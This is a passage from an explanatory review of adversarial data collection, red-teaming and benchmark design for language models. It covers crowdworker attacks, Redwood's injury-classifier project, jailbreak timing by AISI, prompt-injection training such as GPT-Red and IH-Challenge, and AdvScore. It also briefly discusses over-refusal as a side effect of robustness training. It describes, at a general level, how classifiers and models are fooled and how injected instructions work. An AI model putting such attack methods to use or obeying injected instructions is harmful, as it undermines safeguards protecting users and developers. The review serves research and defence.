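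Mixing in ordinary data did not fully solve the problem this time. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on MRQA after training on 23,100 examples from Natural Questions alone. Adding standard questions raised the average to 47.7, and adding a random sample of adversarial questions raised it to 47.0, but adding only the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2. *Beat the AI* found no such loss with mixed data, but it tested on SQuAD, the source of most of the training questions. Mixing in ordinary data seems to protect performance on tests from the same source more reliably than on new ones.

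### Why the studies disagree

A later experiment points the other way. For *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues also assigned workers at random and tested on the same twelve MRQA datasets. When workers had no assistant, training on the questions they wrote against a live model gave an average F1 of 58.8, compared with 52.0 for questions written without a live model. The adversarial data did better on all twelve datasets, with the smallest lead on SQuAD (0.1 points) and the largest on SearchQA (36.6 to 16.5) and DROP (43.4 to 28.1). Adding 2,000 ordinary SQuAD questions to both training sets raised the averages to 60.1 and 56.1, which reduced the lead from 6.8 points to 4.0.

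The two experiments used very different adversarial data. In *Models in the Loop*, only 1.86% of the questions fooled the model, and Bartolo and colleagues kept all the valid questions, including those that didn't fool it. Their training set was therefore closest to the random sample in the study by Kaushik and colleagues, which did only 1 to 3 points worse than standard data. They also had three people check every question. These differences could explain why adversarial data did no worse than standard data, but they less obviously explain a gain of nearly 7 points. Bartolo and colleagues also used a much stronger model in the loop and much smaller training sets (2,000 questions compared with 11,300). Results from so few examples can vary from one training run to the next, and the paper doesn't report that variation.

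The amount of data may also matter. Bartolo and colleagues say adversarial data has its largest advantage when data is scarce, but *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports that standard data does better at first and adversarial data does better after many rounds.

The answer also depends on the baseline. The hate speech project compared a model before and after adversarial training, which doesn't separate the effect of the adversarial method from the effect of more data. *Adversarial NLI* replaced some older training data with new examples, which controls for the amount of data but not for who wrote it. Dinan and colleagues collected their own standard messages as a baseline, and the two randomised experiments used comparable groups of writers.

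The best test of a model depends on its use. Someone who runs a filter for abusive messages should expect attacks, so a gain of 26 points on adversarial messages may justify some false alarms. For a search engine that answers ordinary questions, MRQA is probably a better guide. Even when attacks are automatic, training against one kind can fail to help against another. Tamber and colleagues found that training on HotFlip-style edits did not reliably protect models from content injection, in which the attacker inserts extra material into a text.

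Adversarial data can also underrepresent ordinary inputs because writers stop producing the kinds of question that a model handles well. Kaushik and colleagues compared a sample of 1,130 standard questions with 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT. Questions beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the standard sample to 50 in the adversarial one, and those beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers who wanted the bonus learned to ask about something else. In samples of 100, questions that needed numerical reasoning rose from 7 in the standard set to 18 in the random adversarial sample.

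The effect on training is easy to see from the quantity that training reduces:

average training loss = sum over all inputs x of q(x) × loss on x

Here q(x) is input x's share of the training data. Performance in use depends on the same sum with q(x) replaced by p(x), x's share of the inputs the model will receive. "When" questions made up 13% of the standard sample but 4% of the questions that had fooled BERT. Training on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gives mistakes on "when" questions about a third of the weight they would have in the standard sample. Kaushik and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good results when p differs from q.

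As a remedy, they suggest having workers edit existing questions until the model fails, which should keep the mix of questions closer to normal. Workers would also lose some of the freedom they have when writing questions from scratch.

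## Does more adversarial writing keep helping?

Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial questions mostly didn't improve scores on ordinary tests, but they collected those questions in a single round, against models that never changed. Retraining the model after each round forces writers to find new ways to fool it, so a long enough series of rounds might cover most of what makes a task difficult.

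Eric Wallace, who had also led the Quizbowl study, tested this idea with three colleagues in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Putting a large dataset through twenty rounds would take years, so the study used a small natural language inference task with only ten premises. All were paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, on topics including the physics of sound, experiments on yellow fever and the life of the scientist Michael Faraday. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses and labelled each one as following from the paragraph or not. Using only two labels avoids disputes over the difference between "neutral" and "contradiction".

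Three separate groups of crowdworkers wrote at the same time:

- One group saw no model.
- One group tried to fool a fixed model, a RoBERTa trained on standard inference data.
- One group tried to fool a model that started out as the same RoBERTa but received further training after every round on everything the group had written so far.

Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in all. Workers wrote ten hypotheses about one paragraph at a time, which helped them learn how the model behaved. At least three other people then labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and it stayed in the dataset only if four of the five agreed.

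In the last round, a worker writing without a model stated that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A worker trying to fool the retrained model wrote that Faraday "had at least nine uncles and/or aunts". This follows from the paragraph, but the model got it wrong.

For the test set, eight researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs without a model in the loop, aiming to make them challenging but not to fool any particular model. Fifteen crowdworkers labelled each hypothesis, and the team dropped the 21 that fewer than ten workers labelled correctly. On the rest, individual crowdworkers were 93.2% accurate.

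For the first four rounds, training on the standard data gave the highest accuracy on this test. Its benefit then levelled off, while the adversarial data continued to help. After twenty rounds, the model trained on the retrained-model group's data was 84.4% accurate. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies that the standard-data model was about 79% accurate. The model trained on the fixed-model group's data scored between the two, and the differences between all three were statistically significant.

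Adversarial data can be too specific to the model it was written against, so the team also trained ALBERT, a newer model that no worker had tried to fool. It was 83.1% accurate after training on the standard data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the retrained-model data. The three datasets ranked in the same order as for RoBERTa, but the gap between the best and worst was only about half as large.

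An adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one because it took longer to write and check. The paper argues that adversarial examples were still better value, since adding more standard ones had almost stopped helping.

### Was the adversarial writing more varied?

The team compared equal numbers of hypotheses from each group:

| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
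| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis (BLEU) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share labelled as following, when nearly all words come from the premise | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

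The last two rows measure annotation artifacts. For instance, a hypothesis shouldn't be more likely to follow from a premise just because most of its words are copied from that premise. Both artifacts were weaker in the adversarial data. The grammar also grew more complex from round to round in the retrained-model group, but not in the others.

The differences are modest, and some have more ordinary explanations. Hypotheses in the retrained-model group were 20% longer than those in the group without a model, so they would probably contain more different words even if the writers were no more inventive. The labels were also more evenly balanced, so always choosing the more common label would be right 54.6% of the time on the retrained-model data, compared with 58.5% on the standard data. The model that saw only the hypothesis beat this baseline by 15.1 points on the retrained-model data and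 16.9 on the standard data, so the hypothesis alone was almost as useful for predicting the label in both.

### What can ten paragraphs show?

The experiment is good evidence that the better method can depend on how much data researchers collect, because standard data would have looked better if the experiment had stopped after four rounds. The experiment is much weaker evidence that adversarial data teaches a model to reason better about new texts.

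By the end, each model had trained on about 700 hypotheses per paragraph and was tested on the same paragraphs, so it could have improved by learning their content. For example, one test hypothesis names Faraday's wife as Margaret Hastwell. A model would have an advantage if it had learned from an earlier hypothesis that Margaret was his mother.

The team therefore tried two outside tests: HANS, which targets models that label a hypothesis as following from the premise whenever it shares its words with the premise, and a part of MNLI with kinds of text that are missing from its training set. All three final models scored about the same on both as the RoBERTa model they had started from. The adversarial data did not hurt performance as Kaushik and colleagues had seen, but twenty rounds of it brought no measurable benefit outside the ten paragraphs. The standard data didn't either, so the cause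 may be the small number of premises rather than the adversarial method. Repeating the experiment with thousands of premises would settle this, but it would cost much more.

### A filter that should never miss an injury

Ziegler and colleagues, at the AI safety group Redwood Research, were interested in systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic, so better average accuracy was not their goal. As a harmless stand-in, they used a language model that reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth, and a classifier that blocks the fourth sentence if it introduces an injury to a character. Injuries include illness, death, and anything else at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

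The classifier's threshold was very low, so it blocked any sentence with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%. As a result, it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences. But the language model could try again after a sentence was blocked, and readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

The team attacked the classifier in three stages and retrained it after each:

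1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but received a low score. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, which added 12,514 examples after people had labelled them.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with the help of two tools, which added 4,904 examples.

One tool highlighted the words that most influenced the score, much like the display for Quizbowl writers. When a contractor clicked on a word, the other tool listed plausible replacements from a masked language model, sorted by how far each would lower the score. TextFooler does something similar automatically, but here a person decided whether the passage still described an injury.

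In one of the resulting passages, a character insists he is fine, and his companion tells him to look at his hand. He asks what about it. The next sentence is "It's your only one!" Readers understand that he has lost the other hand, but the original classifier let the sentence through.

To keep the comparison fair, the team removed an ordinary example from the training data for every adversarial one they added. They then paid contractors to attack the classifiers again and measured the average time per success, with these results (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

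| Minutes to find a failure | Original classifier | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With tools | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the effort an attacker needed. It also seems to have removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones, since passages that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too. But contractors had used both kinds of attack to produce the training data, so the table does not show how the classifier would perform against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

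### Why average accuracy can't show this

On ordinary passages, adversarial training made no visible difference. A random sample of 100,033 passages contained 2,447 with injuries. The original classifier missed two of them, and so did the final one. (The classifier from the middle of the project that had trained only on the contractors' unaided attacks missed three.)

These counts are too small to distinguish a good classifier from a better one. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, a sample of 2,447 injuries would contain 2.4 failures on average, and any number from zero to six would be unsurprising. The true rate could therefore have halved without a detectable change in the count.

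A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty but would still measure the wrong thing. An ordinary test estimates

average failure rate = sum over all inputs x of p(x) × fail(x)

where p(x) is again x's share of the inputs, and fail(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. An input that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the sum. Suppose a classifier fails on one type of passage that makes up a millionth of all passages. A random test of 100,000 passages would miss that type entirely about 90% of the time. An attacker doesn't sample from p(x), and needs only one input for which fail(x) is 1.

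Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the original filter let through about three injuries in every 100,000 continuations it accepted, but a contractor with tools could find a failure in 13 minutes. The gap is partly because the rules let contractors write sentences that the story model would never have produced.

### A less favourable second look

A few months later, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and that they "fell well short of that target". He regretted the positive tone of their original announcement.

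After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tools and produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Most of the contractors' examples had been far less blatant, such as one that only hinted that somebody's throat had been cut the day before.

The post blames several choices in the design:

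- The team told contractors to push the score as low as possible, which encouraged borderline injuries. The classifier therefore saw few blatant ones during training.
- They updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tools, so many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it.
- The classifier was small and had only about 6,000 human-written adversarial examples to learn from. With a normal threshold of 50%, it still labelled over 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as safe, although people had found injuries in most of them.

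The post also suggests that the classifier may have learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' rewrites and treat them more cautiously, without understanding injuries any better. If so, it would be much less robust to a different style of attack. More frequent retraining might have prevented this, because writers would have had to make their examples look more like ordinary stories. The twenty-round experiment gives this idea some support, since retraining the model produced better data than leaving it fixed.

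The team did not regard the result as proof that adversarial training can't work, since a better-designed project might have done better.

### Time to find a failure as a measure

Search time is still a useful measure, even though the result was disappointing. If every minute of searching has the same chance of success, the average time to find a failure is 1 divided by that chance, so doubling the average time means halving the chance per minute. But the doubled time was still short. A contractor with tools who worked a 40-hour week would find about 90 failures in the final classifier, compared with about 185 in the original.

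The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now uses this kind of measure for chat models. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to help with many kinds of harmful request it should refuse. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the newer of two models released six months apart took about 40 times as long to break on requests related to biological weapons and other misuse of biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports the increase as 10 minutes to 7 hours. AISI has still broken every system it has tested.

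The time needed to break a model also depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes in other harmful categories. Developers had concentrated their defences on biology, and those defences evidently didn't protect the other categories. Such defences can include separate classifiers that monitor the conversation, so these times can't be credited to retraining alone.

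Other evaluators measure how many attempts or how much money an attack takes. For *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), researchers had forty people attack OpenAI's o1-preview and recorded how many attempts each success required. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, ranks models by the cost of breaking them reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

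All these figures depend on the attacker's skill, tools and incentives. Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier looks 70% harder to fool when the contractors attacking it have no tools than when they do. The measure is therefore most informative when the same people attack two versions of a system under the same rules.

### Repeating the cycle on current models

Companies have adopted the cycle of attack and retraining, often alongside other methods. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems, looked for harmful behaviour in the Phi-3 models. Developers then added training data to correct the problems and returned the models to the red team, repeating the process several times. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), also from Microsoft, recommends such cycles but warns that they cannot guarantee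 safety.

People who defend a system can also repair it without retraining the model. In the online game Tensor Trust, players write instructions to protect an account run by a language model and try to break into other players' accounts. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) analyses 563,349 of these attacks. When players changed their defences after a break-in, the success rate of attacks of the same family against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players. This result is little evidence about other families of attack.

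Recent experiments tend to use a language model to write the training attacks and people to test the trained model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflict. For example, the developer tells the model never to reveal a PIN, and the user tries to get it. During training, an attacking model wrote a message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result. The target model kept changing, as in the twenty-round experiment, but much faster.

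Guo and colleagues then hired 127 people to attack the model before and after this training. Attackers could refine their messages as often as they liked. Everyone who succeeded at a given task against a given model shared a bounty, usually $510, which gave attackers a reason to persist with difficult tasks and keep their methods to themselves.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
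| Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Average attempts per task | 32.8 | 52.4 |
| Success rate per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% |

This result is stronger than Redwood's in one respect. The model was trained on machine-written attacks and tested on attacks written by people, so its resistance did not depend on having seen the same attackers' habits. But people attacked the same types of task that the model had trained on.

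On tests from other sources, the benefit varied. The model's success in resisting one set of attacks from Tensor Trust rose from 76% to 91%, and its success on a set of handwritten conflicts rose from 82% to 89%. On conflicts between two levels of trusted instructions, it stayed at 86%. Guo and colleagues also stopped updating the improved GPT-5-Mini and trained an attacking model specifically against it. The attacking model's success rate started low but gradually climbed, so an attacker who kept adapting could still find new weaknesses.

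### Does resistance spread to new attacks?

OpenAI has since run the cycle on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other. They used a model rather than people to write the attacks because, according to the paper, collections of attacks from people and other sources are small, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them.

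GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 but held back the strongest ones from training, along with whole datasets and all coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-back sets. It resisted every attack in a collection written by people for a 2025 competition.

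Those results show substantial resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but they don't establish that this training caused it, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways. The competition attacks were also already written, so nobody could adapt them to GPT-5.6. In a smaller controlled experiment, which provides clearer evidence for the method, defending models became more robust when the attacker kept learning alongside them than when it stayed fixed.

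Other results suggest that the variety of the training attacks matters a lot. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compares models trained against separate families of machine-made attacks with a control given the same number of unaltered examples. Training on character noise lowered the success rate of character-noise attacks by only 5.8 percentage points and that of related attacks using unusual Unicode characters by 3.7. Training on any single family changed the success rate of an unrelated attack, which altered descriptions, by at most 0.6 points. In *CHASE* (2026), by contrast, an attacking model discovered its own rewordings without templates, and training against them gave broader protection than training against fixed templates.

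Machine-written attacks are hard to keep varied. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to attack their injury classifier in 2022, but its examples were too alike and often contained no injury. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites a more recent study in which attacks became less diverse as attacker and defender trained together. OpenAI saw the same thing when GPT-Red's predecessors faced a single defender, and got more variety by using many defenders with different weaknesses. People may be better at varying their attacks, but the contractors repeated their favourite tricks, so human writers also need a changing target.

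Further rounds usually bring smaller gains. In *CHASE*, three rounds reduced the average success rate of attacks by 76%, with less improvement each time. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that its automatic attack stopped working after two rounds, which shows only that the models could resist that attack. In *ARES* (2026), an automated search found failures 63.5% of the time before repair and 4.3% afterwards. Many of the remaining cases were ambiguous, and the paper argues that trying to eliminate them would make the model refuse too many harmless requests.

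Guo and colleagues measured that side effect. Their training included harmless requests that an attacking model had rewritten to look forbidden, and the model being trained lost points if it refused them. When they left these requests out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the trained model's helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

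## Are human-written adversarial examples better tests?

Adversarial examples can be useful as a test even where they do little for training. The argument is that models quickly reach high scores on ordinary tests, partly by taking shortcuts, but people can still find inputs that those models get wrong.

SuperGLUE, a harder successor to the GLUE language tests, shows how quickly this happens. Its creators invited researchers to submit datasets in 2019 but, according to Bowman and Dahl, had to leave out most of them because BERT already did at least as well as a majority vote of crowdworkers. By 2021, newer models had effectively solved the eight tasks on which BERT had done poorly.

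Scores near the ceiling are hard to compare. A model that is 98.1% accurate makes 5% fewer errors than one that is 98.0% accurate, which is the same relative improvement as going from 80% to 81%. But on a test of 2,000 questions, the two models differ by only two answers. The number of questions needed to detect a difference d between models with an accuracy of about p is roughly proportional to

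p × (1 − p) / d²

This gives 1,600 questions for the step from 80% to 81% and 19,600 for the step from 98.0% to 98.1%, about 12 times as many. Bowman and Dahl put the increase at about a hundredfold. They estimate that a dataset of 500,000 examples, each labelled by ten people, would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

Harder questions are a cheaper solution, and Bowman and Dahl agree that benchmarks must be harder, larger or both. But they object to finding hard questions by keeping those a particular model gets wrong.

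### Different errors can look like fewer errors

Suppose people write 1,000 questions, model A gets 100 of them wrong, and researchers keep only those 100 as a test. They then use the test to compare A with two other models:

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | Errors among the 100 kept | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B | 92% | 60 | 40% |
| C | 80% | 40 | 60% |

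Model C is the worst of the three but has the highest test score, because 160 of its 200 errors are on questions the researchers threw away. Bowman and Dahl warn that such a test rewards models for differing from A, even if they are no better. A developer could exploit this by training a new model on text that A never saw, so that the two make different mistakes.

The *Beat the AI* experiments described earlier provide some evidence of this effect. Retrained copies of RoBERTa did much better than the original on the questions written to fool it, although they differed from it only in their random starting points.

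Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong can also remove whole skills from the test. If model A is good at finding dates, few questions about dates will remain, and a later model that is bad at dates will lose almost no points. Kaushik and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in questions beginning with "when", as described earlier.

Wrong labels, by contrast, become more concentrated under this method. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model gives the true answer to 95% of all questions. It will miss about 49 of the 980 correctly labeled questions. It will also appear to miss about 19 of the 20 mislabeled ones, because its true answer doesn't match the reference. A test built from these 68 apparent errors would have wrong labels on 28% of its questions, compared with 2% in the original set.

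Review by other people is supposed to prevent this, but is difficult when questions require expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of specialist knowledge, rejected questions that leading models could answer. FutureHouse, a research organisation, later concluded that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

Sometimes no label is clearly right. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some regulators have said yes. Bowman and Dahl also cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several inference datasets.

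### Is the test unfair to the model it was built against?

Phang, Chen and colleagues tested several of these worries in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Bowman was one of the four authors, so the study is not fully independent of the original objection.

Most of their experiments used adversarial filtering, which is much cheaper than paying writers and let them try 18 models as the adversary (the model whose failures decide which examples stay in the test). The models ranged from small versions of RoBERTa to large versions of DeBERTa. They took the standard tests from two inference datasets and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. For each adversary, they used AFLite, the filtering method described earlier, to remove the examples that simple classifiers could solve using that adversary's internal representation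 of the text. They then evaluated all 18 models on every filtered test.

The filtered tests were much harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa. Random guessing would score about 33%.

The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to another, especially on the two inference datasets. Some of this was probably noise, because when all the scores are between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model up several places. A very difficult test can therefore be as bad at separating models as a very easy one.

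Chance doesn't explain why the models used as adversaries fell in the ranking. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly every model ranked several places lower on the test filtered with its own base model, and none ranked higher.

Stronger adversaries also left more examples that people disagreed on. Five people had labelled each inference example when the datasets were made, and they agreed less on the examples that survived filtering. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

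In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered a set of MNLI examples without step-by-step reasoning. It was 71% accurate with the loosest requirement for human agreement and 98% accurate with the strictest. Its errors were heavily concentrated on examples that people also dispute, so a test made from those errors would mostly measure how well the model predicts a majority vote.

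Phang and colleagues had much less evidence about human-written examples. They trained the same models on standard data and tested them on *Adversarial NLI* and the *Beat the AI* questions. Most models did no better than chance on the last two rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa clearly did better. RoBERTa-large, the type of model that writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored well below chance.

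This looks like the same penalty, but the experiment included only two of the models that writers had faced, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. The human-written tests were harder for every model, but stronger models still tended to do better, whereas the hardest filtered tests disrupted the ranking of models. This may be because the writers' target models were weaker than the adversaries that caused the worst distortion. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary's own score to judge how difficult a test is.

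### The case for tests that keep changing

Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, accept many of these risks but think people should keep writing new examples. They argue that if a model will be part of a critical system that people use, its average performance is much less interesting than its worst case.

They recommend using a varied group of target models but concede that even this can't include models that don't exist yet. They hope current models are good enough for their shared failures to approximate what future models will find difficult. The *Beat the AI* results support this to some extent, since training on questions written against a much weaker model improved RoBERTa's score on questions written to fool RoBERTa.

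A test that keeps changing makes scores from different years hard to compare. Kiela and colleagues answer that machine translation researchers already accept this, because their annual competition uses new texts each time and nobody expects a score from 2014 to be comparable with one from 2016. To keep some continuity, they suggest testing each model on every earlier round, perhaps giving older rounds less weight.

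These measures reduce the unfairness, but some remains as long as examples written against one set of models are used to compare another. A better solution is to have people attack every model being compared. Each model then faces examples written against its own weaknesses and is scored by how often, or how quickly, people can fool it. Kiela and colleagues propose the live error rate as a measure of progress. Bowman and Dahl similarly propose periodic competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid adversarial examples for each system, alongside regular testing on an ordinary benchmark.

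The two sides therefore disagree more about keeping successful attacks as a permanent test than about using people as attackers. The objections to permanent tests are stronger, but live attacks require new writers and checkers for each comparison, and their results depend on the writers' skill.

Some newer projects use models to filter questions less strictly. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics test whose organisers tried each submitted question on five models and accepted it if no more than three got it right. The organisers also asked contributors to avoid questions that models fail for trivial reasons, such as mistaking a variable called π for the number.

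### AdvScore

A test can stop being adversarial as models improve, or may never have been adversarial if people found it as hard as models did. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) proposed AdvScore, which measures how adversarial a test is by comparing people's and models' answers to the same questions.

Comparing questions by success rate alone can be misleading. The question "What is a capital of Georgia?" could be answered with Atlanta or Tbilisi, depending on which Georgia is meant. If only Tbilisi counts as correct, the question may have the same success rate as a clear but difficult one, such as who founded Tbilisi. But success on the ambiguous question depends mostly on guessing which Georgia was meant, so it is worse than the difficult one at distinguishing people who know more from people who know less.

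AdvScore therefore uses item response theory, a method for analysing exams. It gives each person or model a skill β, and each question a difficulty θ and a discrimination γ. The chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

If skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises as skill increases. A question with a discrimination near zero gives everybody a chance of about 50%. Sung and colleagues estimate these numbers from a table of who answered which questions correctly.

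They then calculate three quantities for each question:

- **The gap (μ)** is the chance of a correct answer for a skilled person minus the chance for a skilled model. "Skilled" means the average skill of those who are above the mean for their group.
- **Disagreement (δ)** is the average amount by which the experts' chances of a correct answer differ from their mean. Experts are people at least one standard deviation above the mean skill.
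- **Informativeness (κ)** is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an answer reveals about skill. At each skill level, the question provides γ² × p × (1 − p) units of information. The total over all skill levels is equal to γ, and κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

The score is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Suppose the skilled people have a skill of 1 and the skilled models a skill of 0. The question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1, and disagreement is 0.05. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.62 for people and 0.38 for models, so the gap is 0.245. Informativeness is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. This gives

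0.245 / 1.05 × 1.632 ≈ 0.38

A positive score means the question is easier for skilled people than for skilled models, and a negative score means the reverse. Informativeness can at most double the gap.

The penalty for disagreement is a weak safeguard against bad questions. Each expert's chance of answering correctly lies between 0 and 1, so the average deviation can't exceed 0.5 and the penalty never removes more than a third of the score. The penalty may also miss ambiguous questions. If a question's discrimination is near zero, every expert's chance is about 50%, so the calculated disagreement is near zero even if the experts gave different answers. Such a question still gets a low score, but only because the gap is also near zero.

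### Four datasets compared

Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four datasets, using answers from people and ten models released between 2020 and 2024. TrickMe is the set of Quizbowl questions from Wallace and colleagues. FM2 contains claims that players of an online game wrote to fool one another. Bamboogle has short questions that each require two facts to answer. One is about the capital of the second largest US state by area. AdvQA is a set of 182 questions that Sung and colleagues collected.

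| Dataset | Gap | Disagreement | Informativeness | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Trivia writers wrote 399 questions for AdvQA in spring 2023, using an interface that showed the answers of two small language models, DistilBERT and T5, and highlighted influential words. An editor then removed or corrected weak questions, and teams of trivia experts flagged others while playing against computers. Sung and colleagues had tried crowdworkers, who often wrote ambiguous questions.

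One AdvQA question asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter in "BRICS". People answered Putin, but GPT-4 answered Russia, stopping one step too early. Another asks which play you get by subtracting four from the group to which Barnard and Smith belong. They belong to the Seven Sisters, a group of American colleges, so the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. Questions that needed common sense or were about lifestyle tended to have the highest scores.

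AdvQA's lead over the other datasets is not very surprising, since its writers competed for prizes based on AdvScore. The scores also depend on which people answered the questions. Teams of trivia experts gave many of the answers for AdvQA, while crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person replied "No idea", while GPT-4 correctly named James Cameron. Bamboogle might have had a positive score if a different group of people had answered it.

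The change in scores over time is more informative, because it comes from testing successive models on the same questions. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA's score declined the least. However, the newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3, far behind the models of late 2026, so AdvQA's score of 0.31 is probably out of date.

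### How well do older adversarial tests hold up?

*Adversarial NLI* lasted longer than GLUE. In 2020, GPT-3 was barely above chance on it when given only a few examples. Even in 2026, its later rounds remain difficult for small models. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 0.8 billion parameters that received each text as a graph of simple statements:

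| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Graph-based model (2026) | 57.6% | 48.0% | 44.9% |

Before it trained on the adversarial data, the graph-based model scored between 28.5% and 33.0%, no better than chance. After this training, its accuracy on SNLI's ordinary examples fell from 89.2% to 78.2%. Nie and colleagues had avoided such a loss by training on ordinary and adversarial data together.

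These scores are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do, because they come from a small model with an unusual input format. But they suggest that the difficulty of the later rounds was not specific to the RoBERTa models the writers were trying to fool.

AdvGLUE has more recent scores for general-purpose models, although it is mostly a test of perturbations, with human-written inputs making up only a small part. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested over 120 models on AdvGLUE and on AdvGLUE++, a much larger set of automatic attacks. They ran the tests of the commercial models in late 2025 and mostly used the smaller, cheaper versions. Averaging their results over five tasks gives:

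| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | MNLI part of AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 67.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2% | 64.0% | 47.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1% | 51.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.0% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

DeBERTa, the best model in 2021, averaged 60.9 on AdvGLUE, so there has been clear progress. The comparison is rough because Deniz and colleagues used 576 examples, while the full test set has 4,978.

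The AdvGLUE++ results are harder to trust as a measure of ability. On its MNLI part, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below the 33% expected from guessing, while the small Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.2%. On another inference task with two labels, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.1% in AdvGLUE but 52.8% in AdvGLUE++, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wrong labels probably account for part of this, since earlier studies found that automatic edits often change the correct answer. If so, a better model would lose points for answering the edited text correctly.

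### Humanity's First Exam
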